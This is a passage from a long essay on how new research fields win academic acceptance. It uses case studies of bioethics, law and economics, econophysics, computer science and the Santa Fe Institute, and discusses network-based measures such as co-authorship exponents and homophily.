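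Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey of over 400 hospitals with more than 200 beds each, only 4.3 percent had an ethics committee, a group that advises on difficult cases. The AMA had opposed such committees, but a new presidential commission published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985, according to Baker, 60 percent of hospitals had one. The exact size of the increase depends on whether the two surveys covered similar hospitals, but committees clearly became more common. In 1988 the body that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent, and virtually all of them now have one.

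Resources and places to recruit were clearly important here. The centres gave people salaries and a journal to publish in, and the graduate programme and required courses brought in new people every year. Framing probably mattered too. Bioethicists relied heavily on short lists of principles. In *A Sociological Account of the Growth of Principlism*, the sociologist John Evans (2000) traces the appeal of these lists to the Western view that people far from a problem should be able to understand and check a public decision about it. An official can check whether a researcher obtained consent much more easily than whether the researcher is wise. Evans adds in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* that theologians lost influence once government agencies became the main audience, because their arguments did not meet the agencies' requirements.

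Bioethics fits the proposition about discontented high-status scholars less well. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor at Harvard Medical School, published an article in a leading medical journal criticising unethical research, but it prompted no immediate action. Many of the people who built the field had no standing in medicine, and Baker calls them "an oddball collection". Some of them may have had high status in theology or philosophy, but counting that as support for the theory makes the proposition easier to satisfy, since almost any movement includes someone who is eminent in some field.

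The bioethicists later lost some of their new authority. According to Evans, in *The History and Future of Bioethics*, the government's views changed after the 1980s and policymakers became less willing to take professional bioethicists' advice. Their place in hospitals and research oversight was more secure. Their case suggests that a field that depends on one powerful customer can lose part of its jurisdiction when that customer loses interest.

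### Why Europe was different for a while

Baker's best argument that neglect mattered is a comparison with Europe. New medical technology was just as disruptive there, he writes, but medical organisations kept making authoritative statements about ethics, and so they kept control. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated rules for euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists any major role. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) quietly limited dialysis to younger patients without involving bioethicists.

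The British half of the comparison holds only until about 1980. In 1967 the doctor Maurice Pappworth revealed that researchers had put NHS patients through dangerous procedures without their knowledge. He wanted a law requiring a committee with at least one outsider to review every research project. Ministers replied that ethical questions were for the medical profession to consider. In 1980 the lawyer Ian Kennedy called for outside scrutiny of medicine in a series of BBC lectures. Some listeners accused him of "doctor bashing", but leading doctors said his views deserved attention.

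Chadwick and Wilson attribute the difference mainly to politics. Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, distrusted professions that regulated themselves. In 1982 it set up an inquiry into in vitro fertilisation and embryo research, appointed the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead it, and gave doctors and scientists a minority of the seats. Kennedy did not support Thatcher, but their demands happened to coincide. He also made his proposal easier to accept by assuring doctors that outsiders were "not interfering but trying to help".

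Philosophers had their own reasons to take part. Warnock had complained in 1960 that philosophers refused to commit themselves to moral opinions, the kind of grievance Frickel and Gross describe. After the government cut university funding in 1981, practical work became a way for philosophers to defend their departments. By the late 1990s, more than a dozen British universities had centres for bioethics or medical law.

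British doctors therefore lost their exclusive control even though, on Baker's account, they had never abandoned the subject. Outsiders can take over a problem more easily when the incumbents neglect it, but it can also be easier when a government stops trusting the incumbents. The sociologist David Reubi found that politicians in Singapore, by contrast, promoted bioethics in the 1990s to reassure foreign scientists and companies that the country was a safe place to invest.

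### What philanthropists can do

Muehlhauser, whose employer funded work on AI risk, found that funders of young fields had already tried most of the obvious methods, often with success. For a research field, these methods include paying for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres.

The John A. Hartford Foundation did most of this for geriatrics, the medical care of old people. By 2012 it had made 560 grants, totalling $451 million, for centres, research and training for doctors, nurses and social workers. It also worked with its grantees to get geriatrics questions into medical licensing exams, which gave every medical school a reason to teach the subject. Some of its projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation.

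Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, shows how funders can expand on a founder's efforts. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and, later, to judges. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. Manne also organised fellowships for economics students who wanted law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic jobs. The John M. Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at elite law schools, and these programmes put pressure on other schools to start their own.

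Manne's field also had plenty of easy work to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago's law school, joked that he had earned tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Fellowship money probably achieves more in a field where a newcomer can publish something useful within weeks.

Other movements grew in ways that a funder could not easily copy. Neoliberals, who argue for free markets and limited government, spent decades cultivating sympathetic academics, but their policies tended to benefit large companies and wealthy people, who could afford to support them. Environmentalists relied much more on small donors and luck. Their major organisations played almost no part in passing the 1969 law that made federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their projects, but lawsuits under it became one of their most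 important tools. Both movements were largely political, so they are weaker evidence of how a research field gains acceptance.

### The limits of case studies

Muehlhauser acknowledges that his evidence is rough. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but the other cases more quickly, spending less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics. He chose cases that had good histories to read and that resembled AI risk research as it looked to him in mid-2016. He also began his search partly with collections of notable achievements in philanthropy. Historians seldom write books about failed fellowship programmes, so a funder cannot estimate the success rate of the obvious methods from his finding that they "often work".

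Histories of successful fields cannot show on their own that workshops and fellowships cause success. If foundations paid for both in a hundred new fields and ten flourished, the histories of those ten would all include workshops and fellowships, but so would the histories of the other ninety. Researchers who study social movements face the same difficulty. *Movement Emergence and Success* recommends comparing attempts to mobilise, or communities that had reason to mobilise, whether or not a movement followed. Federal environmental rules made this possible in its own research by providing a way to identify communities that faced risky projects.

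Frickel and Gross included failed movements among their examples, which is better than studying only successes. But they too chose cases whose outcomes they already knew, and it is easy to find a shortage of resources or a poor choice of words in the history of a failed movement. A stronger test would list new fields early on, perhaps from the applications to a single funder, record each field's money, recruits and prominent supporters, and then follow the fields for twenty years.

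Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies alone reveal little about the broader conditions in which movements arise. He wanted comparative studies of whether movements emerge in the same way in different disciplines and countries, and whether some kinds of university nurture them better. He also suspected that new fields come in waves. Social psychology and criminology appeared in the 1930s, and universities created degrees in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. If he is right, a field's success may depend partly on when its founders started. In 2014 Frickel was still looking for a systematic way to identify movements across many disciplines and decades, and thought data on journal publications might help.

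## How acceptance can be measured

Publication data of the kind Frickel wanted now exist for many fields, but a count of papers shows little except a field's size. To tell the possible outcomes apart, an observer also needs to know who hires the field's researchers, who judges their work and who uses it, and six observations can help with this.

| Observation | Suggests absorption | Suggests a separate field | Suggests a marginal field |
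|---|---|---|---|
| Departments and degrees | Existing departments teach the subject and hire for it | The field has its own departments, centres or degrees | Hardly anyone teaches it |
| Grant panels | Ordinary panels fund its proposals | A funder runs a lasting panel or programme for it | Most proposals fail, or one donor pays for everything |
| Subject codes | Authors file papers under the discipline's usual codes | The field has its own code | No code fits |
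| Share of papers in mainstream venues | High or rising | Low, but outsiders respect the field's own venues | Low, and only members read the field's own venues |
| Citations from other fields | Many, mainly from the parent discipline | A steady number from several disciplines | Few |
| Doctoral students' jobs | Posts in existing departments | Posts in the field's own centres | Mostly jobs outside the field |

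None of these measures is reliable alone. A field may lack its own department because an established discipline has absorbed it or because it is too marginal to get one. Grant counts can mislead when an established discipline takes over a field's name. Someone counting American grants for "nanotechnology" after 2000 would have wrongly concluded that Drexler's movement was a great success.

A new field's share of a discipline's papers depends on the discipline's total output as well as the field's own. If the field doubles its output while the discipline triples its own, the field's share falls by a third, even if editors are just as willing to publish its papers. The same problem affects the share of AI papers that concern safety. Authors can also get into mainstream journals by leaving out the name of their field, which makes a field that has been absorbed into the discipline look smaller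 than it is.

Citations can show influence between people who never meet, but they do not show whether the citing author accepted the work, since critics also cite what they attack. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted co-authorships instead, because writing a paper together is a clearer sign of engagement. They found that 83.1 percent of collaborations in their network of AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one group, but they concede that this measure misses the influence people have through their writing.

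### Accepted by whom?

Econophysics shows how these observations can conflict. Econophysicists use the methods of statistical physics to study economic questions, especially the behaviour of financial markets. The physicist Eugene Stanley coined the name in 1996. *When Physics Became Undisciplined* (Schinckus, 2018) reports that the field has annual conferences and its own subject code, and that by 2008 physics faculties in Warsaw and Wrocław had started graduate courses in it. These are the usual signs of a successful separate field or a new branch of physics.

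Economists were much less welcoming. In *Econophysics: Still fringe after 30 years?*, Bouchaud (2019) wrote that more and more physicists had joined the field without exchanging many ideas with economists. Bouchaud is a physicist at an investment firm, so this is an insider's complaint, but Schinckus, who is also an economist, agrees that the two communities hardly interact. Part of the reason is that they disagree about what a good test is. Econophysicists often judge by eye which probability distribution fits the data, which financial economists regard as unscientific. Economists therefore have a methodological objection as well as territory to defend. *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) replies that the usual picture of physicists naively importing their tools is a caricature, and a convenient one for economists who want to dismiss the work.

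Jobs would give a third impression. Many physicists went into finance, and Imre Kondor took a job at a bank soon after helping to organise a 1997 conference on econophysics. In Physics Today's *The controversial subject of econophysics* (2009), Kondor recalls that he "never met any animosity at all" there, while academics reacted very differently. Counting graduates with good jobs would suggest that the field had been a success, but counting posts in economics departments would probably suggest the opposite. Econophysics found a place in physics and a market in banking but is still marginal in economics, so an indicator of acceptance is only useful if it is clear whose acceptance it measures.

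### How collaboration networks grow

Other researchers have looked for signs of a new field in the way its members work together. Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, collected the papers of eight fields through keyword and citation searches, which specialists checked. For each field they drew a network in which every author is a point and a link joins any two authors who have ever written a paper together in that field. They then compared the number of links, E, with the number of authors, N, as the field grew, and found that a simple formula fits:

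E = A·N^α

A is a constant that differs between fields. The exponent α shows whether authors become better connected as more join the field. If α is 1, links grow in proportion to authors and the average number of co-authors per author stays the same, but if α is above 1, that average rises. For example, if α is 1.2 and the number of authors grows tenfold, the number of links grows by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 15.8, so the average author has about 58 percent more links.

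Bettencourt and Kaiser later added two much larger fields, nanotechnology and sustainability science, in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015). The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Field | Authors | α | Change in links per author when the number of authors doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
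| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

A young field usually consists of small groups that have no co-authors in common. Over time, a few people write papers with members of two groups and so connect them. Once the average number of co-authorship links per author passes a threshold, most of the groups merge into one large group, in which a chain of co-authors connects any two authors. The same kind of sudden change occurs in percolation in physics, when separate clusters join into one that spans a whole material. Fields ranged in size from 18 authors in H5N1 influenza to 6,285 in sustainability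 science when their groups merged.

Bettencourt and Kaiser think researchers can collaborate widely only once they share concepts and techniques. Quantum computing fits this well. Before 1994–95 it had no common framework, and it grew slightly without its researchers becoming better connected. People should therefore be cautious about judging a young field by its exponent, because a low early value can rise after one good idea.

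Cold fusion was the only field in the sample that had failed. Its researchers hoped to produce nuclear fusion near room temperature with simple equipment, but never found solid experimental proof. They published 871 papers but never formed a large connected group. The field's size does not explain this, because H5N1 had fewer researchers and they did form such a group. Bettencourt and Kaiser describe cold fusion as mostly the product of small, disparate efforts.

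The contrast is suggestive, but one failed field can't support a rule about failed fields. The margins of error on the exponents for H5N1 influenza (0.03) and cold fusion (0.02) also nearly meet, although virologists never doubted that bird flu was a proper subject for science. And a low exponent may be a result of exclusion, in which case it is no evidence that the exclusion was fair. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that links spread largely because young researchers take temporary posts at one university after another and write papers at each. Biomedical posts last about a third longer than those in physics, which may be why the biomedical fields have lower exponents. If they are right about how links spread, a field that universities shun will have few young researchers moving between them, and its network will stay fragmented whether or not its claims are any good.

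In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) tested the pattern on many more cases. They used software to sort 189,000 physics papers into 50 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. In 22 topics, researchers went through all the stages and formed a dense, connected group. In 17 they formed only a loose one, and in nine there was little or no sign of a large group. Citron and Way warn that a field can be well established without a large group appearing in the data. Research on the mechanical properties of materials had no large group in their main collection of papers but did in a second database, which covered experimental work better.

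They also questioned whether links last forever. When they deleted links that coauthors had not renewed within two or five years, large groups formed much more slowly or not at all in some topics. The quantum computing network stayed well connected with a five-year limit. An analyst who counts every old collaboration may therefore mistake people who once worked together for a connected community.

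### Growth and cohesion are not acceptance

Fast growth is weak evidence that a field's claims are true. *Failed information epidemics* (Ackermann, 2006) describes how an exciting result can draw in many scientists, who publish intensely until others fail to confirm it. This happened with cold fusion and polywater, a supposed new form of water. During each boom, a graph of papers per year would have looked much like the early graph of a field that lasted.

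Cohesion is better evidence that researchers understand one another, but researchers who understand one another can still be wrong. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe, and astronomers have yet to find one. The people who study them still formed a connected group because they share the mathematics. Bettencourt and Kaiser say that forming such a group is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient. They point out that very large collections of patents and preprints, which nobody would call a single field, go through similar changes.

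A coauthorship network that includes only people who publish in the new field contains no information about outsiders' opinions. If a thousand cryonicists all wrote papers with one another, their network would be highly connected even if it included no cryobiologists. To learn about acceptance, an analyst has to include the established discipline and count the links between the two groups.

### Homophily and its baseline

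Homophily is the tendency of researchers to collaborate with members of their own group. The share of co-authorship links that join two members of the same group is not enough to measure homophily, because many links would fall within groups even if researchers chose their co-authors at random.

Suppose that two groups make up shares s and 1−s of a network. If links form at random, the chance that a link joins two members of the first group is s², and the chance that it joins two members of the second is (1−s)², so the expected share of links within groups is s² + (1−s)². With a 70/30 split, this baseline is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58 percent. If an analyst observes 80 percent, the excess over chance is 22 points out of a possible 42, which puts the network 52 percent of the way from random mixing to complete separation. With a 90/10 split, the baseline is 82 percent, and the same 80 percent would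 mean that people collaborated across groups slightly more than chance predicts.

This calculation is the assortativity coefficient of Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*:

(observed share − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The measure is 0 for random mixing, 1 for complete separation and negative when people favour the other group. The baseline is calculated from each group's share of link ends, which can differ from its share of people. If 70 authors have three links each and 30 authors have seven each, both groups have 210 link ends. The baseline is then 50 percent, instead of the 58 percent that shares of people would give. If 80 percent of links are within groups, the measure is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

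Researchers can also randomly rearrange the network many times to see how often chance alone produces as much homophily as they observed. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) applied this test to computer scientists, accounting for how many links each author had. It found strong homophily by race among White, East Asian and Indian authors, but did not reproduce earlier findings that men favour male co-authors. One explanation it offers is that measuring homophily correctly requires controlling for the network's structure.

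Newman's coefficient is affected by the relative sizes of the groups, which matters for new fields because they are usually much smaller than the disciplines they approach. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, simulated networks in which people's preference for their own group stayed fixed and strong while one group shrank. The coefficient fell from 0.6 towards 0. In a real network of computer scientists, the coefficient for gender rose between 1980 and 2010, while women's share of the network grew from 11 to 21 percent. A version of the coefficient that adjusts for group size stayed near 0.15, which suggests that the rise came from the change in group sizes rather than from growing separation between men and women.

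A single number can also hide differences between the groups. Karimi and Oliveira show that the coefficient can be zero when one group strongly prefers its own members and the other strongly prefers outsiders. Reporting each group's links separately is safer. For example, if a new field's members have 200 links and half are with people in an established discipline, the newcomers would see a lot of collaboration. But if the discipline's members have 20,000 links, the 100 shared links would be only 0.5% of their total, and most of them might never have worked with a newcomer.

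## How computer science claimed a subject of its own

Computer science does well on most of these measures today, with its own departments, degrees, journals and grant programmes. But in 1960 no American university had a computer science department. Many had computers, but the people who worked on them still had to explain why computers needed their own science.

Sceptics doubted that computer science had a subject of its own, because mathematics and engineering seemed to cover it between them. Mathematicians had studied algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that computers follow, long before there were computers, and engineers designed and built the machines. Knuth (1974) stated the sceptics' question in *Computer Science and Its Relation to Mathematics*: why teach so much about computers if they are only useful tools, like electron microscopes? According to Rice and Rosen's *History of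 the Department*, many professors of science and engineering had met computing only through programs in Fortran, an early language for scientific calculation, and assumed there was nothing more to it.

### The first departments

Many universities got their first computer as a gift. During the 1950s IBM donated about 100 computers on condition that the universities teach programming, as Knuth recalled in *George Forsythe and the Development of Computer Science* (1972). Few people thought these courses could grow into a discipline. Knuth was then a mathematics student who programmed as a hobby, and he had no idea he would one day teach the subject.

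Purdue University in Indiana opened the first computer science department in the United States in October 1962, partly because of an open conflict between its mathematicians and their dean. A university committee had wanted a computing centre and a graduate programme since 1959. In 1961 the university's president moved the mathematicians into the engineering school as a new Division of Mathematical Sciences, with a much larger budget. The division's incoming head, Felix Haas, agreed with the president to split it into mathematics, statistics and computer sciences. In *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000*, Rice and Rosen (2002), who both taught there from the early years, say they think the turmoil made it easier to create a department. They can't tell how far the committee's arguments influenced Haas.

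Purdue's new computer science department had no authority over its own students. Its division set the requirements for the PhD, and the division's mathematicians thought nobody should get one without mastering important parts of mathematics. Students of theory or of numerical analysis (the study of how to calculate accurately by machine) could cope with the exams. Students of programming systems had to become expert in mathematics far from their own work, which discouraged several promising ones from pursuing the degree. Purdue awarded its first two doctorates in computer science in 1966, but none in programming systems until 1969. The department got a separate budget the same year.

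At Stanford the campaign was more deliberate. George Forsythe, a numerical analyst, joined the mathematics department in 1957. He wanted to hire specialists in programming and artificial intelligence, which did not count as mathematics. With a dean's support, he founded a computer science division inside the department in 1961, and it became a separate department in January 1965. Knuth went through Forsythe's correspondence from two months of 1964 and found 195 letters. Forty-eight were about recruiting faculty, including two to Knuth, and 36 gave policy advice to outside groups. Forsythe also used rival universities to put pressure on his own. He sent his dean a memo with evidence that Wisconsin was making a major effort, and noted with satisfaction that it had adopted the name "computer science". Other universities pointed to Stanford in the same way.

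Forsythe's main argument was that computers handle much more than numbers. A string of binary digits can stand for a chess piece, a Russian word or a car on a freeway, and he thought the methods for working with such strings were much the same whatever they stood for. No existing department taught those methods. He later added a more tactical reason. He deplored the division of universities into departments, but while it lasted he did not see how computing research could have started without a department of its own.

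Grants were also at stake. Forsythe complained that officials in Washington tended to regard computer science as a part of applied mathematics, so they asked mathematicians which projects to fund. Hamming (1969) repeated this complaint in *One Man's View of Computer Science* to explain why the tedious question "What is computer science?" was worth discussing.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, gave universities a plan to copy in *Curriculum 68*, which described 22 courses with outlines and reading lists. The committee that wrote it had a grant from the National Science Foundation. Samuel Conte, the head of Purdue's computer science department, was a member, and Purdue served as a test bed. *Curriculum 68* included data structures, programming languages, operating systems and artificial intelligence in computer science. It listed algebra,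 mathematical logic and circuit design as related areas, and the committee wanted courses in them developed with the departments concerned. The committee left out the social and economic effects of computing, which it did not consider mainly the responsibility of computer scientists.

The committee admitted that people still debated whether the discipline existed, but it heard more debate about the name. It cited a survey that estimated there were 12 doctoral programmes called "computer science" in 1964–65 and projected 38 by 1968–69. In *Computer Science Curriculum Developments in the 1960s*, Gupta (2007) credits the committee's recommendations with influencing programmes worldwide.

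### Four definitions and their opponents

Computer scientists managed all this without agreeing on what they studied. Their definitions differed partly because they were arguing with different people.

In *Computer Science*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Newell, Perlis and Simon (1967) addressed outsiders who doubted that such a subject could exist. They wrote that wherever there are phenomena, there can be a science to describe and explain them. Just as botanists study plants, computer scientists study computers, by which they meant "living computers", the hardware together with its programs and everything that goes with them. Some sceptics said that computers are artificial and therefore obey no fixed laws. The three replied that the same reasoning would rule out research on superconductivity and hybrid corn. Others said that a computer is an instrument, like a thermometer, and belongs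 to the sciences that use it. They answered that the computer is so new and complex that no other science covers its behaviour. They accepted that engineers study computers too, just as both physicists and engineers study electricity.

Their case depends mostly on their answer about instruments, which they asserted with little argument, even though the sceptics' central objection was that mathematicians and electronics engineers already covered the computer's behaviour between them. The general principle is also too broad, since one could find phenomena surrounding refrigerators too.

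Some computer scientists did not want their field to be defined by the machine. In 1965 members of the Association for Computing Machinery voted 3,794 to 2,203 to rename it the Association for Computing and Information Sciences, but the change failed because it needed a two-thirds majority. Knuth noticed that his colleagues instinctively played down the machine when they defended their discipline, apparently to make it sound more respectable. He thought they had no need to be so self-conscious, though his own favourite definition of computer science, the study of algorithms, also left out computers.

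Knuth, writing in a mathematicians' journal, was answering mathematicians who thought the serious part of computing was already mathematics. He described once asking the mathematician H. B. Mann how to calculate the greatest common divisor of two matrices (square grids of whole numbers). Mann gave him a correct formula eight symbols long. To use it, Knuth would have had to construct two infinite sets, add them together and search through infinitely many matrices for one that matched. The formula defined the answer, but Knuth wanted a procedure that would finish, which one of his students later supplied. Knuth concluded that mathematicians are comfortable with infinite processes and static relationships, while computer scientists look for finite constructions and think about how things change.

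Hamming, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was arguing mostly with people inside the field. In his 1968 lecture as winner of the ACM's Turing Award, he complained that too many teachers of computer science had the instincts of pure mathematicians. Friends who hired programmers kept telling him that graduates could not finish anything on time and wrote fancy programs that did not really work. Hamming thought most work in computing means finding a practical way to do something already known to be possible. He therefore considered "computer engineering" a more accurate name for the field, but one that people were likely to misunderstand.

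Hamming expected departments to need vast sums and thought society paid more willingly for practical returns, so he urged computer scientists to avoid the pure mathematicians' "bragging of uselessness". Tyndall had also wanted public money, but he had sought it by praising the purity of science. Hamming still decided, reluctantly, that students should learn too much mathematics rather than too little, because with too little they would become technicians who programmed what others told them to.

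Twenty years later a task force tried to end the argument. Denning and colleagues (1989), in *Computing as a Discipline*, described three ways of working:

- Theory, from mathematics: define the objects, state a theorem about them, prove it and interpret the result.
- Abstraction, from experimental science: form a hypothesis, build a model that makes a prediction, collect data and analyse them.
- Design, from engineering: state the requirements and specifications, build the system and test it.

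The task force wrote that each of the three appears at every stage of the other two, so it is "irrational to say that any one is fundamental". It crossed the three with nine subareas to make a grid of 27 boxes. Security was not a subarea, because the task force saw it as a concern in all nine. Its main opponents were people who equated computer science with programming. That view was common in the field's own courses, and the task force believed it drove away the best students. It also reported that too many people found the 1967 definition circular, and that the definition seemed flippant to outsiders.

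The grid is more convincing as a compromise than as a definition. It gave theorists, experimenters and builders a column each, so nobody had to accept that their own work was secondary. People continued to argue about what computer science was. In the National Research Council's *Computer Science* (2004), Gerald Sussman of MIT repeated his long-held view that it "is not a science" and that its significance has little to do with computers. Universities had been hiring computer scientists for over half a century when Rapaport (2017), in *What Is Computer Science?*, surveyed the competing definitions and concluded that the field was a "portmanteau" study of a family of topics.

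### Results for mathematicians

A mathematician told Knuth that he would recognise computer science as worthwhile once it contained 1,000 deep theorems. Knuth thought deep algorithms should count too. Even with those included, he could find only perhaps 50 in 1974, which he explained by the field's youth.

A short result about sorting shows the kind of theorem the field could offer. Suppose a program has to put n items in order and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can start in n! different orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1, and the program has to tell all of these apart. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k cases. The program therefore needs enough comparisons, in the worst case, to satisfy

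2^k ≥ n!, which means k ≥ log₂(n!)

For large n, log₂(n!) grows in proportion to n log n. For 1,000 items, the formula gives a minimum of 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 8,977. Comparing every possible pair would take 499,500.

Timing a few sorting programs shows which of them is fastest. The lower bound on comparisons applies to every program that sorts by comparing items, including those nobody has written yet, so none can always sort 1,000 items in 5,000 comparisons. Mathematicians could check the proof by their usual standards, but few of them were asking how much work a task requires. In 1970 Forsythe saw very little evidence that mathematicians were interested in how fast algorithms run or how much storage they need.

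Theorists gained a recognised place anyway. Mahoney's *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature* reports that by 1970 theoretical computer science had its own textbooks and a heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarises new publications for mathematicians.

### A quarrel about proof

Some computer scientists wanted to apply mathematical standards to everyday programming too. They hoped to verify programs by proving in formal logic that a program does what its specification requires. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, said the project was bound to fail. Perlis was one of the three signers of the 1967 letter.

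They first argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read its proof, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it, and that mistakes can survive even that. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before somebody found the flaw. They described a program verification as a very long series of shallow steps. They wrote that nobody will run down the hall to tell a friend about it and nobody will ever read it, so it never gets the scrutiny that makes a proof believable.

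De Millo and colleagues also thought that real software is fundamentally different from the short algorithms that verifiers practised on. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Such specifications can fill volumes and change daily, and a proof about one version of a program may be useless for the next. Requirements also start out informal, and no formal proof can show that someone translated them correctly into a specification. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that engineers build reliable bridges without taking "reliable" to mean "perfect".

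Allan Pomerantz, a reader in business, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* of the ACM's magazine that the article was the first he had enjoyed there since joining in 1973, and that it explained why he should not wait for formal proofs of his company's programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote in. In a later comment on his own *Letter to the Editor*, he granted that the article had made excellent observations, but he thought it framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive verifiers with unrealistic hopes.

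Lamport seems to have been right. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no automatic verifier would ever approve a complex, real-life program, but in 2009 an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. People do not need to read every line of such a proof, because a much smaller program checks it. Their point about specifications has held up better, since a program can match its specification exactly and still do something nobody wanted.

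The two sides disagreed about whether to judge a program as mathematicians judge a theorem or as engineers judge a bridge. In the 1960s, Purdue's mathematicians had decided how much mathematics a computer scientist had to know. By 1979, computer scientists were arguing about standards of proof among themselves, in their own magazine, which is a fair sign that they had gained authority over the subject.

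### Conference papers and tenure

They had less control over promotion. Tenure decisions usually go to a university-wide committee whose members are used to counting journal articles. This suited theorists better than people who built systems. Computing had needed little more than paper and punched cards in its early years at places like Purdue, but during the 1970s most departments began to add laboratory work. Researchers who built systems preferred to publish at conferences, where specialists refereed the papers and results came out quickly, but most other disciplines treat a conference paper as a preliminary report that counts for little. A researcher could also spend years on a chip or an operating system and produce only a few papers.

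The National Science Foundation was concerned enough to ask for a study. The National Research Council's *Academic Careers for Experimental Computer Scientists and Engineers* (1994) reported that many experimentalists believed "the academic career deck is stacked against them". The study committee expected the "paper counters" in the tenure process to penalize experimentalists for publishing at conferences. It recommended that universities give well-refereed conference papers as much weight as journal articles, because the field moved fast and researchers shared their results mainly through conferences. The committee could point to impressive products of experimental research, including relational databases and window systems.

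In 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, made a similar case in a memo by David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman. They wrote that computer scientists prefer conferences to journals, and that software and chips also convey ideas. A committee that counts only journal articles therefore misses much of what a candidate has achieved. They wanted committees to consider the work's impact and ask outside experts about it.

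Computer scientists had an obvious interest in both recommendations, which amounted to asking other disciplines to trust their standards. But a chemist on a tenure committee could check part of the case by finding out how many submissions a conference rejects or how many people use a candidate's software. Unlike George Combe, who had asked lay audiences to overrule the experts on phrenology, computer scientists asked committees to consult different experts, who by the 1990s held chairs at the same universities. Computer science departments now routinely hire and promote people largely on their conference papers.

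### Demand and argument

Computer science also had students whom employers badly wanted, an advantage cryonics never had. Forsythe remarked in 1959 that industry was luring away most mathematics undergraduates as soon as they graduated. At Purdue, the number of first-year students majoring in computer science rose from 80–100 in the early 1970s to more than 500 in 1981. Rice and Rosen report that in one year of the early 1980s, 9 percent of American high school graduates wanted to study the subject. Purdue's administrators offered the department more posts, but the offer carried little risk because the department could not fill the posts it already had.

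Government funding was also widespread. Besides the National Science Foundation's grant for Curriculum 68, the Department of Defense supported Newell and Simon's research, and the US Army helped pay for the attack on program verification. Purdue's research funding in computer science grew from $447,000 in 1980 to $3.6 million in 1989.

The surge in students came more than fifteen years after the first departments opened, so it cannot explain why universities created them. Earlier demand for programmers and IBM's free machines explain more. But a shortage of programmers did not require a new discipline. The Curriculum 68 committee expected most programmers in business, science and engineering to continue training in those subjects. Demand did not bring respect, either. Purdue's department consistently ranked in the national top ten during the 1970s but still had to keep persuading the rest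 of the university that it was valuable and permanent.

Knuth thought every university would eventually have got a computer science department, and that Forsythe made it happen sooner. He was writing a tribute to a friend, in which he might have been expected to claim more. Demand from students and employers, along with federal money, probably guaranteed computing a place in universities. The arguments had more effect on whether it would have its own department, and on who would set the exams and judge the grant proposals. Computer science could also flourish without a separate department, as it did within electrical engineering at MIT, where engineers had built some of the early computers.

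## How complexity science built an institute outside the universities

George Forsythe and his allies wanted a place for computer science inside the universities, but the founders of complexity science thought universities were badly suited to new fields and started a private institute instead. Complexity science is the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as economies, immune systems and ecosystems, whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. Its best-known centre is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico. A group of senior scientists, most of them from the nearby Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, set it up in 1984.

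### Famous names and very little money

George Cowan, a chemist who had worked on the atomic bomb, began holding weekly discussions at Los Alamos in 1982 about a new kind of institute. German's *Conception to birth*, a history published by the institute, reports that the group wanted a school that would award PhDs but have no departments. Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics, explained why at a dinner in 1983. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together, he said, had to request money from one department or the other.

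The founders agreed much less about what to study. In *Complexity sciences*, the sociologist Fabrizio Li Vigni used the institute's archives and 198 interviews to reconstruct how the field developed. Some founders wanted to work on artificial intelligence, others on cognitive science or biology, and they settled on complex systems only after several discussions, whereas computer scientists were already working with computers before they asked for departments.

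The founders tried out their plan at two workshops in the autumn of 1984, and about 90 percent of the scientists they invited accepted. They included Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics from Princeton, who later joined the institute's board. In 1988 Cowan told the institute's bulletin that its "National Academy types and Nobel winners" had made the idea of complexity "look more respectable".

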